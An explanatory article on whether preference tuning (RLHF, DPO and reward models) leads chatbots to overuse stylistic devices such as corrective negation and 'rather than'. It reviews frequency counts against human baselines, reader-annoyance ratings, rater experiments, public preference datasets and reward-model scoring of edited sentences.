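# How preference tuning can make a language model repeat a few stylistic devices

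## Stylistic devices and the training that shapes a chatbot's prose

A stylistic device is a recurring choice of form, such as a word, a punctuation mark or a sentence pattern, that a writer could change while keeping most of the content. Chatbots built on large language models overuse a few of these devices, including the em dash, words like "delve" and "intricate", and corrective negation, which rejects one alternative and asserts another, as in "it's not X, it's Y", "not X but Y" or "Y rather than X". A common explanation is preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from comparisons between two responses.

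An invented passage about community gardens shows the habit at full strength:

> A community garden isn't just a patch of land, it's a living classroom. The people who join aren't simply growing vegetables; they're growing trust. And success is not about the size of the harvest but about the friendships that take root along the way.

A plain version of the same thought:

> Neighbours who share a community garden learn from one another and come to trust one another. Many value the friendships more than the harvest.

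The first passage is 44 words long and contains three corrections of claims nobody had made. The second is 26 words long and omits little except a metaphor about classrooms.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) identifies the pattern as epanorthosis, an ancient rhetorical figure in which a speaker goes back to a statement to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. Cicero used it against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Boggia's modern examples are in the style of sales pages, such as "We do not sell products. We build experiences."

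Corrective negation is often useful, too. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, study its Mandarin form, *bushi X, ershi Y*, and check whether the context made X a real possibility and whether rejecting X adds information. One of their examples is a diagnosis of a computer fault, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" (the disk is slowing the computer down, and the processor is fine). This sentence helps a user who has just upgraded the processor and seen no improvement. The correction is unnecessary if nothing in the conversation has suggested that the processor is at fault, or if the answer has already ruled it out.

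Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin form appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as often per 10,000 Chinese characters in the answers of five commercial models as in a human reference. Why would a model repeat a device that people use sparingly, in places that don't call for it? Juzek and Ward ask the same question about single words in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts probably comes from language models, and found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data was the cause. They then turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known kind of preference tuning.

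### From raw text to preference tuning

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model reads a vast body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the objective as maximising the probability of the training text, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

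Prediction of this kind pulls the model towards the frequencies in its data. The essay *Epistemic calibration*, which is mostly about image generators, describes the ideal case. If 2% of the waterfall photographs in the training data included a rainbow, then 2% of the waterfalls the model drew would too. Real models only approximate this, but by the same reasoning a base model that continues a newspaper article should use corrective negation about as often as newspapers do, which is why the chatbots' habit is puzzling.

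In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. It is still trained to predict text, but from a much narrower set, so it now learns to match how often devices appear in the examples. People don't always write these examples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the roughly one million SFT examples used to train Tülu 3, a family of models with a fully open training recipe, as mostly synthetic, with much of the text produced by GPT-4o and other language models. An SFT model can therefore pick up a device from older chatbots before preference tuning begins.

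Preference tuning follows. Training now shifts the model towards the better of two responses instead of having it copy a text. According to Lambert's summary, the early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT and about 100,000 prompts for the comparisons. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. The leading commercial models go through many more rounds, and their developers do not publish the full details, so the three-stage sequence is a simplification for the models whose prose people complain about.

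Lambert's book compares how two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, one saved after SFT and the other after preference tuning, answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version answered in four paragraphs of ordinary prose. The later version gave similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold labels. A single pair of answers is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how preference tuning can change an answer's form much more than its content.

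### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". An invented example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Is it worth keeping a diary? |
| Chosen | Yes, if you make it easy to keep up. Leave a notebook by your bed and write three lines each night about something you'd like to remember. A diary isn't a record of your days, it's a conversation with yourself. |
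| Rejected | Keeping a diary can be worth it. Many people keep a diary and find that it has benefits. You could write in it every day or only sometimes, depending on what you prefer. |

The chosen response is better in several ways. It gives advice that someone could follow tonight, and it also happens to end on a corrective negation. The pair doesn't record which of these features led the rater to choose it. Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, so both responses can be poor, or both correct. Some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly still uses only which response they preferred.

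The rater may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in a person's place. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of "rather than" in research papers on language processing, examines four public datasets. GPT-4 judged the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback and GPT-4o the 270,000 pairs of the Tülu 3 mixture, while people judged the 7,000 pairs of HelpSteer2 and the 22,000 of HelpSteer3. According to Lambert, the balance between human and machine labels is unknown for the newest commercial models. The balance matters because a preference for a device could start with people or with judges that are themselves chatbots.

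### What the formulas reward

To learn from pairs, training needs a link between "A won" and a number. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two responses to it, and $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are their scores. $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $A$, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If $A$ scores 0.2 higher than $B$, the probability is 55%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the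 probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model supplies these scores. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a complete response. As Lambert describes it, training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over the pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training can therefore reduce the loss through any features of the text that help the model score the chosen response above the rejected one.

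The language model then trains against the finished reward model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible responses to the prompt $x$. $X$ is the collection of prompts, $y$ is a response that the model generates, $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for it, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have come apart: it is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid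 x))$, with a further average over prompts. It is zero when the models agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference model would seldom produce. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of that departure.

So the objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalizes drift from the starting model. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from that starting point to increase its reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

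Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. They start from the RLHF objective and work out which model would maximise it for a given reward. Turned around, the result expresses the reward of a response as $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses in a pair share a prompt, so this extra term cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference between their scores. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

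$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The other symbols mean the same as before. The formula rewards a model for raising the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

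At the first step the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that the chosen response wins is 50% for every pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1, raising that chance to 73% requires the chosen response's probability to grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the rejected one's. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a response of 200 tokens an average rise of about 5% per token is enough. Training can therefore lower the loss through small changes to many word choices.

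Each of the three formulas takes one prompt and one or two responses as input. None has a term for how often a phrase turns up across a thousand answers. The KL penalty comes closest, since a rising rate is a departure from the reference model, but it penalizes welcome and unwelcome departures alike. *Epistemic calibration* compares this to a wall of televisions in a shop, where buyers pick the brightest screen, and argues that people who prefer the more vivid of two images may not want every image to be that vivid. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue similarly that a disavowal can seem careful in a single response, and that the harm appears only when the construction recurs throughout a paper and across a literature.

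### The hypothesis in four steps

A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why do LLMs so often say it's not a X* suggested that the preferred responses in RLHF or DPO data are full of such phrases and the rejected ones almost free of them, so training teaches the model to use them everywhere. Its writer called this a random theory after ten minutes' thought. Zamaraeva and colleagues later tested a more careful version, in which even a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Boggia also thinks RLHF is probably the decisive cause, but concedes that this is an inference from research on single words.

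The hypothesis has four steps. All four must be true for the full explanation to hold, and each could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. **Raters favour the device.** Given two responses of similar substance, people or LLM judges choose the one with the device more often than chance. The margin may be small.

2. **Training learns a reward for it.** The reward model, or the implicit reward in DPO, gives a response a higher score because of the device. Suppose that raters like clear explanations and that clear explanations tend to contain corrective negation. Training might then pick up the clarity and leave the negation alone, in which case the first step would hold in the data and this one would fail.

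3. **Optimisation raises its rate.** The language model comes to use the device more often than the reference model did, despite the KL penalty. To account for the complaints about chatbots, the rise has to be large even where the raters' preference was slight.

4. **The higher rate spreads to other contexts.** The prompts in the public datasets that Zamaraeva and colleagues examined are general requests to an assistant, far from scientific writing. If the hypothesis is right, a habit that pays off on such requests also appears in research papers and other kinds of text where no rater ever rewarded it.

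## How often models use the devices, compared with people

Research papers on language processing are a good place to measure how often the devices appear, because thousands of them predate ChatGPT. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers from 2019 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and in 1,821 papers that researchers posted online between January and September 2026. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The share of papers containing the phrase rose from 36% to 94%, and the average 2026 paper used it eight times.

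A general preference for contrast doesn't explain this, because some near-synonyms became rarer. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 per 1,000 words, and "as opposed to" fell from 0.025 to 0.007. "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201, and the true rise is probably steeper. In a check of 50 matches from each set of papers, 38% of those from 2019 were real instances, compared with 94% of those from 2026. Multiplying the rates by these shares gives 0.019 and 0.189, a tenfold rise.

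Nobody knows how much of the 2026 papers language models wrote. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore had three OpenAI models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, 200 from each period. The first drafts contained "rather than" at these rates per 1,000 words:

| Writer | From 2019 titles and abstracts | From 2026 titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
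| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used the phrase at close to the human rate of 2019, although its papers were under 1,500 words long instead of the requested 6,400. The two newer models used it in all 400 of their papers. On a smaller set of sources, the rates for three recent Claude models were in between. Working from 2019 abstracts, the Claude models used the phrase 0.72 to 0.89 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.07 for the original authors. Working from 2026 abstracts, they roughly matched the authors. Many of those authors may have written with the help of a similar model, which would explain the match, but the match doesn't prove it.

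Counting one phrase can also miss a switch to another form of the same device. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to an automated review, its rate of "rather than" on the 2019 topics fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77.

### Different models, different devices

GPT-4o used "rather than" sparingly, but not other devices. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took thousands of human texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic prose and speech. They gave a model the first 500 words or so of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with what the human author had written next. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or produced unusable output, 8,290 remained.

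GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, writing, for example, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. The difference was much larger for some individual words. "Camaraderie" was 162 times as common as in the human text, and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of the model's continuations across all genres, was 155 times as common.

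The study also covered two sizes of Llama 3, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned versions shared GPT-4o's grammatical tendencies but differed in some of the words they overused. The larger one used "unease" 63 times as often as people did. The base models were much closer to the human texts in both grammar and vocabulary, and the larger models were no closer than the smaller ones. This fits the idea that later training adds the devices, but it can't separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, because the instruction-tuned versions had both. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same surplus of participial clauses and nominalisations in other models, in almost every kind of text, though the Qwen models' fiction was an exception.

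Reinhart and colleagues asked their models to imitate a given author, whereas *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, measured how models write by default. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues' summary, it compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine models wrote on matched topics. GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing, a broad category that includes "rather than", "not just" and "does not", about 12 times as often as the human writers. Claude used "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often, and Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often. But Astra used the best-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than people did.

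The mix of devices therefore changes from one version to the next, and a model can lose a well-known habit while keeping many lesser-known ones. Druck's team counts any word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 still had 2,548 tells, although its overall word choice was 19% closer to the human sample than its predecessor's. By contrast, an October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that the GPT models had moved further from human word choice.

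Large multiples can mislead when a word or phrase is rare in human writing. If people use a word twice in a million words and a model uses it a hundred times as often, it still appears only once in 5,000 words. A search through many thousands of phrases for those that pass a twofold threshold will also pick up some rare ones by chance. The 12-fold figure for corrective framing is more informative than the 82-fold figure for one pattern because it pools several common constructions.

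### Where models overshoot and where they undershoot

Boggia measured corrective negation in English texts by three sizes of Claude across eight genres, counting "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". Boggia cut every text into windows of a few hundred words and tested each difference between human and model writing by shuffling the labels 5,000 times. The *p* value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

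| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words (windows) | Claude rate per 10,000 words (windows) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 (21) | 1.4 (18) | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 (128) | 2.0 (28) | 0.89 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 (47) | 7.8 (18) | 0.28 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 (84) | 4.1 (18) | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 (75) | 1.3 (21) | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 (71) | 22.0 (18) | 0.37 |
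| Oratory | 14.9 (19) | 33.5 (17) | 0.03 |
| Promotional | no baseline | 26.4 (18) | none |

In speeches, the models used the device about twice as often as the human orators, and the two larger models accounted for all of the excess. In informal answers to questions, the models used it about a sixth as often as people did. The differences in the other genres could easily be due to chance. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes a model use the device everywhere, since ordinary question answering is the genre closest to what chatbots usually do.

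The evidence is thin, however. The seventeen windows of oratory total perhaps 5,000 words, so at the measured rate they contain fewer than twenty instances. Boggia also ran seven tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a *p* value below about 0.007, and neither result is close to that.

Other work supports the narrower point that overuse varies by genre. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that recent models overuse several constructions that are hard to process, such as nouns turned into verbs, but less so in essays than in conversations. In scientific prose, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations in text that models had modified, but all the features in that analysis together explained only 5.6% of the variation.

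### What a mismatched baseline does to the numbers

A ratio such as "five times as often as people" depends as much on which people are chosen for comparison as on the model. Boggia's human speeches include ones by Lincoln, Jefferson and Theodore Roosevelt, the argumentative essay is Mill's *On Liberty*, and the fiction is by Conan Doyle. These writers match the models' genres but wrote a century or more earlier, so part of any gap may come from changes in English prose since then.

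The counting method can also distort a comparison. Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand and found that 82% of its hits in model text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where "but" was usually used for something else. If the English version had the same weakness, the rates for informal answers would fall to about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, nearly closing the gap between them. The gap in oratory would grow from twofold to about elevenfold. The Italian figures may not apply to English, but they show how much a detector that is less accurate on human text could change both results.

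Peng and colleagues' comparison in Mandarin has a similar problem, because the human texts were written for different prompts. The researchers collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The rate of *bushi X, ershi Y* ranged from 2.38 per 10,000 Chinese characters for GLM to 8.68 for DeepSeek, with GPT at 4.59. The human texts include medical advice from online communities, examination answers and student essays. Their overall rate was 0.942, but it varied from 0.2 in professional tasks to 1.3 in general question answering.

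The whole human reference also contains only 38 instances, so the true human rate could be about a third higher or lower than measured. That is too little to close even the smallest gap. The difference in tasks is a more serious concern. One of the model answers is a champion swimmer's victory speech, where the figure is far more likely to appear than in a worked examination solution. However, the detector counted some forms in the human texts that it ignored in the models' answers, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

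Reinhart and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by comparing each continuation with what the same author wrote next. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also divides the gap between model and human by the variation between two consecutive passages of human text, so a difference counts as large only if it exceeds the normal variation in human writing.

### Whether a correction is needed

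Even with a perfect baseline, a high rate would not establish misuse, because frequent use can be appropriate. Human argument in Boggia's sample contains corrective negation about 14 times as often as encyclopedic prose, but this difference doesn't show that Mill misused it. Someone who answers many mistaken questions will need to make many corrections. Finding misuse requires reading each instance in context.

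Peng and colleagues assessed each use with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions. They first checked whether the sentence conflicts with the facts, attributes to someone a view they don't hold, or derails the answer. They classed a use with any of these faults as defective.

Any other use is substantive if it actually replaces X with Y, the context makes X a real possibility, and rejecting X adds information. The example of the slow computer meets the last two conditions. Otherwise, the use is optional, meaning correct but unneeded. The first two examples below paraphrase answers from the study, and the third is invented.

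| Outcome | Example | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | A swimmer long troubled by injury says in a victory speech that what comes to mind is not the finish but years of early mornings. | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional | A commentary says that Messi's World Cup title matters not because he finally won but because it completed a long redemption. | 52.8% | 33.3% |
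| Defective | "Water is not a chemical but a natural substance." | 1.3% | 3.0% |

A new champion would naturally think of the finish, and the history of injury gives a reason to set it aside. The sentence in the Messi commentary raises and rejects the idea that the title was just a win, which nobody had suggested.

So the models seldom said anything false with the construction, but just over half of their uses were unneeded. In 24% of all uses, nothing in the context had raised X, compared with 12% in the human sample. In another 28%, the answer had already made the correction, compared with 21% for humans. These repeated corrections tend to come late, at a median position 86% of the way through the answer, and a third of them follow a phrase that signals a summary, so many are just rhetorical endings. The substantive corrections tend to come about a third of the way through.

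If these shares held for each of the five models, optional uses would make up roughly 55% to 66% of the excess over the human rate. Most of the rest would be substantive corrections, which the models also make more often than the people in the reference did. The extra corrections could reflect a real difference in behaviour, or prompts that call for more correction than student essays do.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model answers, and people audited its labels. Codex, another AI system, labelled the 33 human uses without that audit, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on the outcome in 77.

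### What readers find annoying

A correction that a linguist judges unneeded may not bother anyone, so Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested whether readers found such corrections annoying. Two of the team, A1 and A2, both experienced reviewers of papers in the field, each labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than". They saw one sentence of context on either side and didn't know which paper or year a use came from. They were to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them for any reason.

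A1 found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and 1.6% of the 2019 uses. A2 found 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses. They rarely picked the same sentences. Of 652 uses from 2026, 116 annoyed at least one of them and only 13 annoyed both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 across the whole set. When a sentence was repeated without warning, A1 gave the same label 76% of the time and A2 84%. Each was far more consistent about what annoyed them than the two were with each other, so carelessness explains only part of their disagreement.

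A small chance of annoyance per use can still spoil a whole paper. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For A1, $p$ is 0.115, so a single use has an 11.5% chance of causing annoyance. The chance rises to 52% with six uses (the median in 2026) and 91% with twenty. Applied to the actual counts in the 2026 papers, the formula gives 51% for A1 and 42% for A2. For the 2019 papers, it gives about 1% for A1 and at most 1% for A2.

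Heavy users of the phrase didn't place it more carefully than others, so this didn't inflate the estimate. In papers with 35 or more uses, each reader was annoyed by 12% of the sampled uses. However, the uses that annoyed A2 clustered in particular papers, which breaks the assumption of independence and probably makes the 42% too high.

The uses that annoyed readers tended to praise one alternative and criticize the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". GPT-6-sol rated how favourably each sentence presented each of its two alternatives, from −2 to +2, without seeing the readers' labels. In the 2026 uses that annoyed A1, the favoured alternative scored an average of 2.21 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.86 in the uses A1 accepted. For A2, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94.

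Disavowals were a second source of annoyance. In a disavowal, authors reject a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set of about 400 uses that included model-written papers, A1 found 52% of disavowals annoying, compared with 9% of other uses. A2 found 21% and 5% annoying. Two language models sorted these uses, and both labelled 19 of the 67 from GPT-5.6-sol as disavowals. They agreed on none among the 40 from 2019 papers or the 46 from GPT-4o. So the newer model differs in how it uses the device as well as in how often.

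Revision seems to add disavowals. In a further set that only A1 has labelled, 10% of the uses in Claude's first drafts were annoying, compared with 23% in its revisions, mostly because the revisions had a larger share of disavowals. A model may disclaim more after reading criticism of overclaiming in a review, though Zamaraeva and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The panel had only two readers, and both expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. The blind labels kept them from applying that expectation to particular papers, but the task may have made them more alert to the phrase in general. Two colleagues who took no part in these judgments guessed whether short passages came from a person or a model. Even with passages from 2019 papers, they suspected a model about twice as often when the passage contained "rather than" as when it contained no such contrast. Neither could tell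 the GPT-written passages from the 2019 ones better than chance.

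## Whether raters and reward models favour the devices

The two readers in the annoyance study each judged a thousand uses of "rather than", whereas a rater in preference tuning compares two answers at a time. A phrase that annoys someone who has been reading it for days could therefore still help an answer win a single comparison. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility for overused words by imitating the raters' task.

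### An experiment with overused words

Juzek and Ward first listed words that a model may use more often because of training after pre-training. They took 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue each one from its first half. The Base version had only been pre-trained, while the Instruct version had also gone through SFT and DPO. Each wrote more than two million words. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in Instruct's text than in the human-written second halves of the same abstracts.

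A few words got onto the list by accident. For example, "radar" rose from 0.6 to 16.4 per million because several abstracts were about radar and only Instruct's output stayed on that subject. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT and DPO, so a second experiment tested whether raters like the words.

Juzek and Ward built pairs of abstracts that differed mainly in how many of the listed words they contained. GPT-4o reduced 50 real abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers kept the 8,710 that had 90 to 110 words and contained none of 21 notorious words, such as "delve", which raters might recognise. To score an abstract, they added up the percentage increase from Base to Instruct for every word in it and divided the total by 1,000. Each "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, while each "of", which rose by 2%, adds 0.002. They then paired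 the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts on the same topic and kept 30 pairs with large gaps in score and similar lengths. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

The 400 recruits came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire their raters there. Each recruit compared 20 of the pairs, along with five items that checked their attention and English. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 people who failed the attention checks, 18 who answered too fast to have read the texts and 11 who finished fewer than ten items. The remaining 213 people supplied 4,039 ratings.

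Raters chose the high-scoring abstract over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a lead of only about 0.1 in log-odds for a whole abstract. A chi-square test gives a *p* value below 0.01, but the test assumes independent ratings, and these 4,039 ratings came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same estimate of 52.4%, with a *p* value below 0.001. However, that *p* value is for a test of whether the rate differs from zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. Against 50%, the model's estimate and standard error give a *p* value of about 0.13 and a plausible range of roughly 49% to 55%. The experiment is therefore compatible with a slight preference for the words or with none.

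When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" had in earlier work. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the averages imply that only about eight of the 30 pairs had the word in the high-scoring abstract. If they are right, a device helps an answer only as long as raters don't recognise it as a habit of chatbots.

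### What raters chose in public datasets

Public preference datasets contain far more comparisons than any experiment, and they record choices that developers really used for training. In four such datasets, two judged by language models and two by people, Zamaraeva and colleagues noted which of several contrast patterns appeared in each response. Because raters tend to prefer longer responses, they then fitted a conditional logistic model that takes length into account:

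$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(b\,(d_A - d_B) + c\,(\log \ell_A - \log \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $d_A$ is 1 if response $A$ contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, $\ell_A$ is the length of $A$, and $d_B$ and $\ell_B$ are the same quantities for $B$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a two-feature score, with weights $b$ and $c$ estimated from the data. The pattern multiplies a response's odds of winning by the odds ratio $e^b$, so a ratio of 1 means the pattern makes no difference.

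| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The odds ratio of 1.37 for "rather than" in HelpSteer2 means that a response with the phrase beats one of equal length without it about 58% of the time. The figure is 55% in HelpSteer3 and 52% in Tülu 3, and UltraFeedback shows no effect. The association is stronger among people than among LLM judges, so it can't be due only to LLM judges favouring LLM-written prose. "Not only X but Y" raised the odds of winning in all four datasets.

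Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The LLM judges chose responses with "not X but Y" less often than those without it, about 45% of the time in Tülu 3, even though this pattern is a standard form of corrective negation. HelpSteer3's raters favoured every form in the table, including "instead of", which has become rarer in research papers since 2019. If raters' taste alone decided which devices spread, "instead of" should have become more common along with "rather than". The raters may have been rewarding something that accompanies all these phrases, such as a careful comparison of alternatives. The table reports twenty estimates from an exploratory analysis, so the small departures from 1 are weak evidence.

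Peng and colleagues looked for the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* in the Tülu 3 data and in the preference data for OLMo 2, another open model. It appeared in 14.7% more chosen answers than rejected ones in Tülu 3, and in 26.5% more in OLMo 2. These percentages come from very few answers, because most of the data is not in Chinese. In Tülu 3 the construction appeared in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers, out of about 272,000 pairs. In OLMo 2 it appeared in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers, out of about 377,000 pairs.

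The gaps also disappear once the analysis adjusts for each answer's length and share of Chinese text. The adjusted odds ratios are 0.95 for Tülu 3 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and 1.04 for OLMo 2 (0.84 to 1.29). Nearly all of the Tülu 3 prompts are also in OLMo 2, so the second dataset does not independently confirm the first. These data neither support nor rule out a modest preference for the Mandarin form.

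### Reward models and edited sentences

Two responses in a dataset differ in countless ways. A reward model can score any text, however, so researchers can change one clause and see how the score moves. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this with 424 sentences containing "rather than", 90 of them from 2019 papers and the rest from 2026 papers. They prepared three versions of each, as in this invented example:

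- **Original:** "We report the median score rather than the mean."
- **Replacement:** "We report the median score for each test set."
- **Deletion:** "We report the median score."

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacement clauses, which contained no contrast and were within one word of the originals in length. Four Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models scored each version as a reply to a user who gave the preceding sentence of the paper and asked for the next one. The table gives the average differences in score.

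| Reward model | Original minus deletion | Replacement minus deletion | Original minus replacement | Sentences where the original beat the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 70% |

All four models scored the original well above the version without the clause. More than half of that gain came from having any clause there, and the rest is the original's advantage over the replacement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.26 corresponds to a 56% chance of winning and a lead of 1.13 to a 76% chance. GPT-6-sol rated the three versions almost equally positive, so differences in sentiment don't account for the advantage.

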